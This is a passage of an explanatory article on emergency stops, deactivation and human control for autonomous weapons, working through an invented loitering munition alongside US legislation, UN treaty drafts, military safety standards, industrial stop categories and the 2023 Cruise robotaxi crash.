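The demand for monitoring data is clear enough, but the demand for fail-safe manual control is harder to interpret. In engineering, a fail-safe device ends up in a safe condition when something breaks. A munition that has lost its radio link can do that by disarming itself, but a human cannot control it without the link. If Congress meant that manual control must always be available, the rule would exclude weapons that fly beyond the range of their link. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

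The draft would also write the directive's review process into statute, so that weakening it would require an act of Congress. At present the executive branch can rewrite the directive at any time, as the June memorandum showed. Another provision would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which later designers could use to learn how often stops work in practice.

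The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text, so they have support from both parties. But the committee's June draft does not bind the Pentagon until both chambers agree on a common text and the president signs it, and provisions often change or disappear before then.

### What "and/or" permits in the UN draft

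The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of the members' delegations, drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

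The December 18 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) lists measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The draft does not define these terms. In the convention's rules on landmines, a self-destructing mine blows itself up, a self-neutralising one makes itself inoperable, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a vital component such as its battery runs out.

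With "and/or", any one of the four means is enough. Applied to versions of the invented munition, the clause works out like this:

| Version of the munition | Does it satisfy the clause? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can permanently disable the fuze by radio, and nothing on board acts by itself | Yes, if the command takes effect in time | Jamming blocks the command |
| It has no radio, and a timer makes the warhead inert at the end of the permitted flight | Yes | It attacks a tractor before the time is up |
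| It has both the radio command and the timer | Yes | It attacks a tractor while the enemy is jamming, before the time is up |
| The operator can call it off one target, after which it resumes its search | No, read literally | It makes the same mistake with the next tractor |

The timer alone satisfies the clause because "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation. As worded, the clause allows a munition to kill the wrong people and destroy itself an hour later. The timer keeps an unused weapon from remaining a danger, which is also its purpose in a mine, but it cannot correct a wrong choice of target.

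The UN clause and the American definition of supervision also set different requirements. If an operator can only call a munition off a single target, it would count as operator-supervised in the United States, provided the abort works in time, but it would fail the UN clause because it can still attack afterwards. The munition with only a timer passes the UN clause but could never count as operator-supervised. A manufacturer that wants to satisfy both texts has to provide both an abort and some form of deactivation.

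The "and/or" leaves the choice of mechanisms entirely to each state. This loose wording can be defended, because not every mechanism suits every weapon. A gun on a crewed ship should not self-destruct, and a munition without a radio cannot receive a command. But the drafters could have tied the choice to the circumstances, for instance by requiring an onboard mechanism wherever an enemy can jam the link.

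The December draft also includes measures to limit harm before anyone has to intervene. It says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. If the limit is one engagement per weapon, 40 single-use munitions can still destroy 40 tractors. To contain a blind spot that the munitions share, the limit has to count attacks across the whole operation. The draft would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it names real-time machine learning as one way this could happen.

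### The text the experts adopted in September 2026

When the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons met for its last session, paragraph 36 of the draft still included a clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, listed that ability among the parts of the paragraph that states should keep.

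Three days later, on the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt. The group adopted a report by consensus that evening, but only after heavy editing. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Tan, US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. The deletions included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that ethics be considered. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), drawing on the same investigation, highlights the loss of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes from a few delegations.

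None of these accounts mentions the deactivation clause, but none lists all the deletions either. Two other statements suggest that the list of measures probably survived in some form. On September 4, a few hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to paragraph 36D as dealing with mission parameters, according to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript, so the list still existed at that point. And when the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report, he described it as specifying how control and human judgement are exercised, along with "relevant measures in this regard". This evidence doesn't show whether deactivation is still on the list. Anyone who wants to rely on the clause would need to check the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

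The order of two words may matter too. The December draft called for "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both nouns, while the chair and Turkey's delegate afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text follows that order, a government could argue that "human" applies only to "judgment", so control by an onboard monitor counts even if no human can intervene.

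The chair also put on record that paragraph 25's characterisation of the weapons covered depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition that can select and attack targets by itself would therefore fall under the UN text even if its users always require an operator's approval. The US directive can treat the same munition as semi-autonomous. However, the UN text treats a weapon differently when it is sent against a particular formation that personnel identified themselves, because humans have then determined the group of targets.

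### The November conference and the states' positions

The experts recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse their elements and decide on further work. The conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and treaty supporters brought a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In August it had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

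The conference ended without a mandate for a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), at around two in the morning on the last night the draft still provided for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Løvold wants a treaty and calls the result non-committal, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

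In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important means of complying with the law of war. But Russia considers existing law sufficient, sees advantages in autonomous weapons, and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Each military would then set its own standard for emergency stops.

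Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. Its delegate added that references to control and human judgement do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This is partly right, since a timer or a geographical limit can stop a weapon without a human watching. Turkey also opposes using the experts' work as a basis for a binding agreement.

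The American position is harder to explain, because the United States helped to delete much of what it requires of itself. Its directive, for example, requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, which is close to requiring that they be predictable. One explanation is that a government can revise its own directive alone but not a treaty. Another is an argument that the US mission to the UN made in 2016, according to Just Security. The mission said the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The right choice of stops also depends on the environment, but that is a better argument for rules that vary with the circumstances than for having no rules.

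Austria's delegate took the opposite view, arguing that separate national interpretations could undermine international law, that humans must always stay in control, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. In ICRC (2026), the Red Cross backed the prohibitions in the July draft and warned against weakening the draft's characterisation of the weapons. Human Rights Watch wants to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people. The United Kingdom and China sided with neither Russia nor Austria. Both welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that all members could accept, but neither committed to a treaty at that meeting.

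### Missing numbers

Neither the 2023 directive nor the December 2025 draft states how many stops a weapon needs or how often a stop may fail. The Arms Control Association's summary of the Senate text mentions no such figures either. The texts say little more about placement. The UN draft implies that a self-destruct mechanism is on board, since the weapon must "incorporate" it, but a state can choose remote deactivation instead.

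States can agree on figures, as they did for self-destruction in the convention's rules on landmines. A single figure would be harder to set for autonomous weapons, which range from ships' guns to drones. The developer and the buyer therefore have to turn words such as "timely", "acceptable" and "fail-safe" into testable quantities. For the invented munition, a contract would have to define "timely" in seconds, and the right number depends on the munition's altitude, its dive speed and how long a command takes to reach it.

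## Analysing where and how the weapon will be used

How many seconds count as "timely" depends on the deployment, and so do the other figures that a contract for a stop needs. A designer can work them out in six steps:

1. List the harms. Include those a stop can cause, such as a disarmed munition falling on a house or a ship losing its defence.
2. Find the point of no return for each harm and each stop.
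3. Compute the time available between the first sign of an error and the point of no return.
4. Establish who and what is nearby, how reliable communications are, and what an enemy will do to disturb them.
5. Choose a safe state that suits the place.
6. Set the operating limits: the area, duration, target types, number of engagements and conditions within which the weapon may attack.

The third step is a subtraction:

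$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{arrive}} - t_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first sign of an error to the harm, $t_{\text{arrive}}$ is the time a stop command takes to reach the weapon, and $t_{\text{effect}}$ is the time the weapon takes to carry it out. Subtracting $t_{\text{arrive}}$ and $t_{\text{effect}}$ from $t_{\text{harm}}$ gives the time available to notice the error and decide. If no time is left, that stop can't prevent that harm, however alert the operator is, and the designer needs a faster stop or tighter limits.

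For the fourth step, Tan and colleagues say that any machine-learning system becomes riskier as its surroundings become more open and as it affects more people. A cleaning robot meets far more kinds of weather and terrain in a park than in an apartment. A battlefield is at least as open as a park, and it changes with the seasons. A road that carries only army lorries in winter may be full of tractors at harvest time.

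The developer can analyse only the deployments the buyer has in mind, so the unit that uses the weapon has to repeat the analysis for the actual place and day. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, argues that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control measures at the point of use.

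### Ranking the hazards

A list of harms soon grows too long to treat every entry alike. American weapons programmes rank theirs with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E. It sorts each possible accident by severity and probability. "Catastrophic" means at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. The two lower grades cover lesser injuries and losses. The two ratings together give a risk level:

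| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A deadly hazard stays above "Low" unless the designer eliminates it, and under the standard, training and warnings don't count as elimination. A "High" rating doesn't rule out a weapon. The responsible authority must formally accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and for the two highest levels a representative of the users must also agree.

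The severity scale rates an error as "Catastrophic" whether it kills one tractor driver or forty. When weapons share a classifier, they also share its blind spots, but a programme that relies on the matrix alone could give a blind spot across the whole fleet the same rating as an isolated error. The designer should therefore list the shared failure as a separate hazard and record how many people it could kill.

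Probability is the weaker half of the method where software is concerned. The standard concedes that nobody can derive a program's probability of failure from historical data, as engineers do for hardware. It therefore adds a second scale, which asks how much control the software has. The more control, the more thoroughly the programme must examine it. For hazards that could kill, the scale works like this, with invented examples:

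| Degree of software control | Example | Required examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can detect a fault and safely intervene | A munition without a radio | Requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | A munition whose dive an operator can abort | The same |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | A munition that needs approval for each attack and has such backups | The same without the code |
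| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but safety doesn't depend on the operator's reaction | A planning map | Requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |

A fifth category covers software with no bearing on safety. Under the first two rows, a developer who fits an abort still has to examine the attack software, which is sensible because the abort may fail. The second category also includes displays that an operator has to act on immediately, so the program that displays the munition's video needs as much scrutiny as the one that steers the dive. Examining the code is less useful for a learned classifier than the table implies, because a reviewer can't tell from the code how the classifier will behave.

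The standard also ranks remedies. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, such as by using a smaller warhead. Engineered safety features, such as an automatic timer, come third, warning devices fourth, and procedures and training last. A manual abort is harder to rank because its hardware is an engineered feature but depends on a warning and the operator's training to work. For deadly hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone.

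The 2012 version of the safety standard MIL-STD-882E mainly addressed accidents to personnel, equipment and the environment. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes how a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm led to a revision. The plan called for safety reviews to cover features such as rendering a weapon safe, a pre-planned abort after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield. The revision, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), is more modest. According to Hales, it defines civilian harm and adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements a programme should identify and document. None of the changes Hales lists requires a developer to fit an abort.

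### Searching for unsafe control actions

A ranking is only as good as the list of hazards it is based on, and lists made by asking how parts could fail miss accidents in which every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands instead. The analyst names the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls what, and asks how each command could lead to a loss. Each way this could happen is called an unsafe control action, and the analyst then works out the scenarios that could produce it.

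There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the invented munition's abort command, they might look like this:

- The abort is missing when the situation calls for it. The operator also takes the tractor for armour, or jamming blocks the signal.
- The abort itself causes harm. The munition pulls out of a dive over open fields, runs out of power and comes down in a village.
- The abort comes at the wrong time. The software accepts aborts only during the dive and discards one that the operator sent a second before it began.
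- The abort ends too soon. The munition pulls up, resumes its search and selects the same tractor again.

In the last case, every part worked and the abort did what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong. The remedy is a new requirement that, after an abort, the munition must not attack the same object again without an operator's permission.

STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on the Pentagon's risk matrix, tries to combine the two methods by keeping a matrix but replacing probability with a measure of how effective the countermeasures are. This suits learned components, because nobody knows their error rate on inputs unlike their training data. But someone still has to judge how effective each countermeasure is, and that person can be as overoptimistic about an abort function as about a classifier.

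### Human control that depends on the context

Hazard analysis doesn't settle how much of the decision to attack a human should keep. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no single answer fits every weapon. A rule that counts a commander's planning as sufficient control lets a loitering munition loose among civilians, while a rule that demands close control of everything would ban guns that shoot down incoming missiles. They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part prescribes one of five levels:

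1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Level 3 may suffice against targets that planners have already identified, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Level 4 is acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, and level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming each make a weapon less predictable, so weapons with any of these features require level 1 or 2 even where level 3 or 4 would otherwise be acceptable.

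The hypothetical munition loiters, relies on a learned classifier and flies with 39 others. Under the proposed rules, an operator would have to choose every target, and even a perfect abort would not make up for leaving that choice to the munition. The American directive is more permissive, and no treaty contains the proposed rules. They are useful to a designer because they tie the level of control to verifiable facts about the deployment.

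Under the proposal, occasional enemy jamming of the link only delays the munition, but constant jamming makes it useless, even though defeating jamming is one of the main reasons for giving munitions autonomy. Civilians near the front benefit from the rule in both cases, so the disagreement is about how much military advantage to give up to protect them.

Under the exception for defensive guns, Level 4 still requires a human who can veto an attack, yet Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that a split-second defence may be too fast for human reactions. The operator of such a gun may rarely be able to use the veto in practice, so protection comes mainly from limits on what the gun is allowed to shoot at.

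### Limits for when no stop can reach the weapon

Operating limits hold without anyone sending a command. Boulanin and colleagues explain why they matter so much for autonomous weapons: the surroundings trigger the attack, so the user doesn't know its exact target, time or place in advance. A weapon that can roam further and stay active longer encounters more objects, and its surroundings have more time to change. If a munition can fly in any direction at speed *v* for a time *t*, it can reach an area of

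$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

Halving the flight time cuts this area to a quarter. A fixed boundary can reduce it further, and the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems included confining weapons to a defined perimeter in its December 2025 draft.

For single-use munitions, the number of vehicles destroyed by mistake can't exceed the smallest of three numbers:

$$W \le \min(N,\,E,\,V)$$

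The number of vehicles destroyed by mistake can be no higher than the smallest of *N*, the number of munitions; *E*, the number of attacks permitted in the whole operation; and *V*, the number of vehicles the classifier could mistake for a target while the munitions are active. Suppose 40 munitions search an area with 12 tractors that the classifier could mistake for targets, and another drives in every five minutes. In an hour *V* reaches 24, so up to 24 tractors could be lost. Cutting the search to 20 minutes lowers the maximum to 16. Permitting only four attacks lowers it to four, however many tractors drive in.

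The limit on attacks is the most powerful of these and the hardest to enforce. The munitions have to share data on their attacks to keep a count across the fleet, and jamming interrupts that too. A commander can avoid the problem by launching four munitions and checking the results before launching four more. This takes longer, and the remaining targets may hide in the meantime.

Each limit also depends on something that can fail. A boundary on the map works only if the munition's position estimate is accurate. A commander's knowledge that a valley is free of civilians may be an hour out of date by the end of the flight. The weakest limit is one on target types that the classifier itself enforces, because it fails when the classifier mislabels an object. That limit needs a separate measurement, such as detection of the radar emissions that a Harpy homes in on.

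Boulanin and colleagues point out that people and objects can gain or lose legal protection within moments, so a technical description of the target can't prevent unlawful attacks by itself, even if the weapon identifies the target correctly. The ICRC (2026) would narrow the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a farmhouse that is a target only while soldiers occupy it, but soldiers surrendering beside their tank would still be at risk.

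Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that limits can replace human control unless they are so tight that the targeting decision is plainly a human's. They accept an order to destroy one particular line of tanks, but not a "kill box", an area in which a missile looks for targets itself. Their example is the British Brimstone missile. An early version worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a human pick the target with a laser. The case shows that a military user found a kill box too loose for that war, but it is weaker evidence about an armoured battle in an empty desert, where the box might contain only tanks.

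### Three deployments compared

The steps lead to very different requirements for different weapons. All three cases below are invented:

| | Gun defending a ship at sea | Sentry gun near a village | Loitering munition over farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst wrong attack | Shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft | Kills a villager | Kills a tractor driver |
| Harm from a needless stop | A missile hits the ship | An intruder gets past, unless guards respond | A wasted munition or a missed target |
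| Point of no return | Each round leaves the barrel | Each round leaves the barrel | The munition is too close to turn away |
| Time to decide | A few seconds or none | Seconds to minutes as someone approaches | At most the length of the dive |
| People nearby | The crew, and few outsiders | Villagers, every day | Unknown, and changing during the flight |
| Communications | Wiring on board | A cable, which an enemy can cut | Radio, which an enemy can jam |
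| Likely enemy action | Many missiles at once | Fighters dressed as villagers | Jamming, camouflage and decoys |
| Safe state | Under attack, still firing at missiles; otherwise, holding fire | Holding fire, still watching, with a guard alerted | Disarmed and on empty ground |
| Useful limits | Only fast objects heading for the ship | A fixed arc and short range | A small area, a short flight and few munitions at a time |
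| Amoroso and Tamburrini's level | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A wrong attack by any of the three weapons is "Catastrophic" under the American standard, so severity alone doesn't separate them. They differ in the second row, where needlessly stopping the ship's gun can also be "Catastrophic".

The sentry shows how much location matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone, at level 3, on the grounds that civilians are absent there. The same gun would move up to the default levels beside a village, where civilians are present. The ICRC would go further and prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people directly, which would rule out both sentries if they could fire without a human's approval.

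### The invented munition in figures

From here on, the example of the loitering munition has fixed values. They are invented and describe no real product:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Munitions in the operation | 40, all with the same classifier |
| Flight time | 60 minutes |
| Final dive | 1,500 m at 50 m/s, so 30 seconds |
| Radio link | Jammed 15% of the time |
| Time for an abort to arrive | 1 second |
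| Time for the munition to turn away | 4 seconds |

An abort takes 1 + 4 = 5 seconds to work, and the munition covers 250 m in that time, so an abort sent within 250 m of the target is too late. At best, if the error is visible from the start of the dive, the operator has 30 − 5 = 25 seconds to notice it and decide. If the operator can recognise the tractor only from 500 m away, 10 seconds before impact, they have 5 seconds to act, minus any delay in the video. A command that disables the fuze instantly on arrival would work if sent at least 1 second, or 50 m, before impact.

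The effect of 15% jamming depends on how long each interruption lasts. Over an hour, 15% comes to nine minutes of lost contact. If that time were split into hundreds of one-second gaps, the transmitter could repeat the command and most aborts would arrive slightly late. If it came in a few long interruptions, an abort sent during one of them would not arrive in time. The example assumes long interruptions, so 15% of aborts fail.

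On average, jamming cuts off 6 of the 40 munitions. If jamming affects each one independently, a command to the whole fleet has about a 0.15% chance (0.85⁴⁰) of reaching all 40 at once. If one jammer covers the entire area, the command reaches all 40 munitions 85% of the time and none otherwise. The average is the same, but in the second case a blind spot in the shared classifier could coincide with a complete loss of control.

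The remote abort would not be enough even if the operator never made a mistake. If 1% of attacks would hit the wrong target without an abort, as assumed earlier, and 15% of aborts fail, 0.15% of attacks would still hit the wrong target. That is 1,500 times the one-in-a-million threshold below which an accident counts as improbable under the American standard.

For this deployment, the analysis yields requirements that a tester can check:

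- An abort turns the munition away within 5 seconds of the operator's command.
- After an abort, the munition does not attack the same object again without permission.
- At least one stop works while the link is jammed.
- At least one stop can halt all 40 munitions without relying on their classifier.
- A stopped munition disarms itself and comes down on empty ground.
- The number of munitions in the air at any time does not exceed the number of wrong attacks the commander is prepared to risk.

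## Choosing the type of stop

The designer uses an analysis of the deployment to determine which safe state the weapon should end in and how many seconds it has to get there. As a rule, the stop should be the mildest type that reaches that state in time, because someone will eventually trigger it by mistake.

The table below compares ten types of stop by what they physically interrupt, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe. The last three are permanent and come from the international rules on landmines. The speeds are rough estimates for small weapons and exclude the time a command takes to arrive.

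| Type | What it interrupts | Speed | Reversible? | State it leaves | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Permission to shoot | Under a second | Yes | Loaded and still tracking | A real attacker gets through |
| Abort of one engagement | Guidance towards one target | Seconds, because the airframe has to turn | Yes | Working and searching again | The weapon picks the same wrong target again |
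| Return to human approval | The software's authority to attack | Under a second | Yes | Working, but waiting for an operator | No attacks at all while the link is down |
| Manual takeover | The software's control of steering or aim | Seconds, while the operator gets oriented | Yes | Under the operator's control | Steering errors, or a lost link halfway through |
| Disabling the firing circuit | The path from the trigger to the explosive | A fraction of a second | Depends on the fuze | Still moving, but unable to explode | The airframe hits something, and a warhead lies on the ground |
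| Power cut | Electricity to the whole weapon | At once, though movement continues | Rarely in flight | Motionless on the ground, falling in the air | An uncontrolled fall, perhaps with an armed warhead |
| Flight termination | Thrust or lift | Seconds, until it hits the ground | No | A wreck | The wreck lands on someone |
| Self-destruct | The whole weapon | Milliseconds | No | Fragments | The explosion itself |
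| Self-deactivation | The energy supply, which runs out | Hours to months | No | Inert, with its explosive inside | The weapon stays live until the energy is gone |
| Self-neutralisation | A part the weapon can't work without | Seconds | No | Inert, with its explosive inside | Finders can't tell it from a live one |

### Stops that leave the weapon working

An order to hold fire stops a gun from shooting but keeps its sensors on the target. It can't stop rounds already in the air, so a gun that fires 75 rounds a second sends out another 75 for each second the order is late. Because the gun can resume firing at once, a mistaken order does little harm in most places, except on a ship with a missile a few seconds away.

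Some loitering munitions already have an abort. AeroVironment, the American manufacturer of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off an attack and later send the munition at the same target or another one. The smallest Switchblade fits in a soldier's pack, so an abort doesn't require a large or expensive airframe. The example is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because a Switchblade operator has chosen the target and is already watching it when something looks wrong. Someone overseeing 40 munitions that choose their own targets would first have to find the right screen.

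An abort stops one munition, but the other 39 may share its error. A return to human approval handles this better because the software can no longer attack on its own authority, but the operator can still use the munitions against real tanks. It depends on the link, so any munition cut off by jamming would miss the command and keep attacking on its own.

Manual takeover needs much more from the link than the other stops in this group. The transmitter can repeat a short abort command until it gets through, but steering requires continuous video in one direction and continuous commands in the other. If contact drops during a takeover, the developer should have the munition stay disarmed until contact returns, because going back to automatic mode may resume the attack that the operator took over to prevent. Since an operator can steer only one munition at a time, takeover is not an adequate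 response to an error that several munitions share.

### Stops that disable the weapon

A typical fuze keeps the warhead safe either by holding a barrier between the small, sensitive detonator and the main charge or by leaving the capacitor that fires the detonator uncharged. Arming removes the barrier or charges the capacitor. To disable the firing circuit, the weapon moves the barrier back or drains the capacitor.

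Draining can be very fast. If it takes a tenth of a second, the invented munition travels 5 m in that time, compared with 200 m while it turns away. But many fuzes can't return to safe once armed, so a developer who wants this stop has to plan for it when choosing the fuze.

A disarmed munition can still kill. Suppose it weighs 10 kg. At 50 m/s it hits with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10\times 50^2=12{,}500\ \text{joules}$$

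which is the energy of a one-tonne car at 18 km/h, concentrated on a much smaller area. The tractor driver might die, but people standing 20 m away would probably be unhurt, and many of them would not be if the warhead exploded.

Cutting all power is a good way to stop a sentry gun on a mast, provided the gun can't fire without electricity. It is a bad way to stop a munition in flight, because the munition loses its steering and radio together and nobody can correct its course. A power cut also may not disarm the warhead, because a capacitor can stay charged for some time afterwards. To make a power cut safe, the designer has to add a circuit that drains the capacitor whenever the supply fails.

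Flight termination brings an aircraft down on purpose, for instance by stopping the engine, locking the control surfaces so that it spins, or opening a parachute. Test ranges use it on rockets and drones that leave their planned course, under strict reliability standards. Someone who triggers it needs to know what lies ahead of the aircraft as well as below it. Without drag or lift, an object at height *h* and horizontal speed *v* lands at a distance of

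$$d=v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 500 m up and at 50 m/s, the fall takes about 10 seconds and ends about 500 m further on. Drag shortens the distance, and an airframe that still glides lengthens it. A test range keeps people out of the area where the wreck may fall, but an army at war seldom can.

### Cutting the power or stopping under control first

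Designers of factory machines face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which the trade magazine Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts at once and lets the machine coast to a halt.
- Category 1 uses the power to brake the machine and removes it when everything stands still.
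- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because after a category 2 stop the machine could start again without any further step. Stored energy is a reason to prefer category 1. In the magazine's example, a heavy flywheel keeps spinning long after a power cut and is dangerous the whole time, so it is safer to brake it under power first. A munition stores energy in its height, speed and explosive, and cutting its power removes none of these.

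The categories are more useful for weapons when a designer applies them to separate parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the international standard on emergency stops, gives three examples of removing power: switching off the electricity to a motor, declutching the moving parts, and blocking the fluid supply to a ram. None of them requires switching off the whole machine. The standard also notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. A munition's steering may likewise have to keep running. The firing circuit should therefore get a category 0 stop and the airframe a category 1 stop, so that the munition disarms at once, flies under power to empty ground and shuts down there.

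Weapons developers don't have to follow any of this. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes weapons and any machinery specially built for military purposes. But ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, is a good checklist, and the invented munition's abort does badly on it.

ISO 13850 requires a stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. Software that accepts an abort only during the dive breaks this rule, and so does a radio command that jamming blocks 15% of the time. The stop's one limit is that it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped worker. A stop that cuts power to a munition's self-neutralisation mechanism would exceed that limit.

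The stop must also stay in force until a human deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. By this standard, an abort after which the munition resumes its search is only a category 2 stop. The analysis of the deployment produced a weaker requirement, that the munition must not attack the same object again without permission. That is enough if the operator aborted because a civilian car drove up to a real tank. But if the classifier mistook a tractor for a tank, it could make the same mistake with the next tractor, so the stop should block all attacks until the operator lifts it. Lifting it should allow the munition to search again but not to resume the aborted dive.

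The hardest requirement to meet is that people should be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. A worker can do this with an industrial press because a stopped press rarely hurts anyone. An operator with separate buttons for "abort", "disarm" and "destroy" has to work out in a few seconds what lies under the munition. The designer can avoid this problem by providing one button and deciding in advance what it does in each location. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a gun defending a ship against missiles nearly meets that condition.

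Using one button for every emergency removes options that a well-informed operator could use, such as steering the munition onto a second, real target. A sensible compromise is to keep those options on the ordinary controls and reserve the emergency button for the response chosen in advance.

### A harmful manoeuvre after a successful stop

If the designer decides in advance what follows a stop, that decision can itself injure people. This happened with a driverless taxi in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and came to a halt with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what followed from the reports of the company's outside investigators:

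| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stands still |
| 1.83 seconds | It begins to pull over to the side of the road |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi comes to its final halt |

In those seven seconds the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes the same distance.

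Pulling over was a safety measure meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software selected between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved in a collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over. The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map also contributed.

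The industry calls the taxi's intended end state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop, which may not carry the least risk. "Safe state" can mislead in the same way, because whether a munition is safe depends on where it is.

Koopman's main advice is to wait for remote staff before moving again after a collision. The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before it moved again. The staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, so a pause of little more than 3 seconds would have let them connect first, though they would have needed longer to understand what they saw. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, warned in its recall notice that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise changed its software, and the new version would have kept the taxi where it was.

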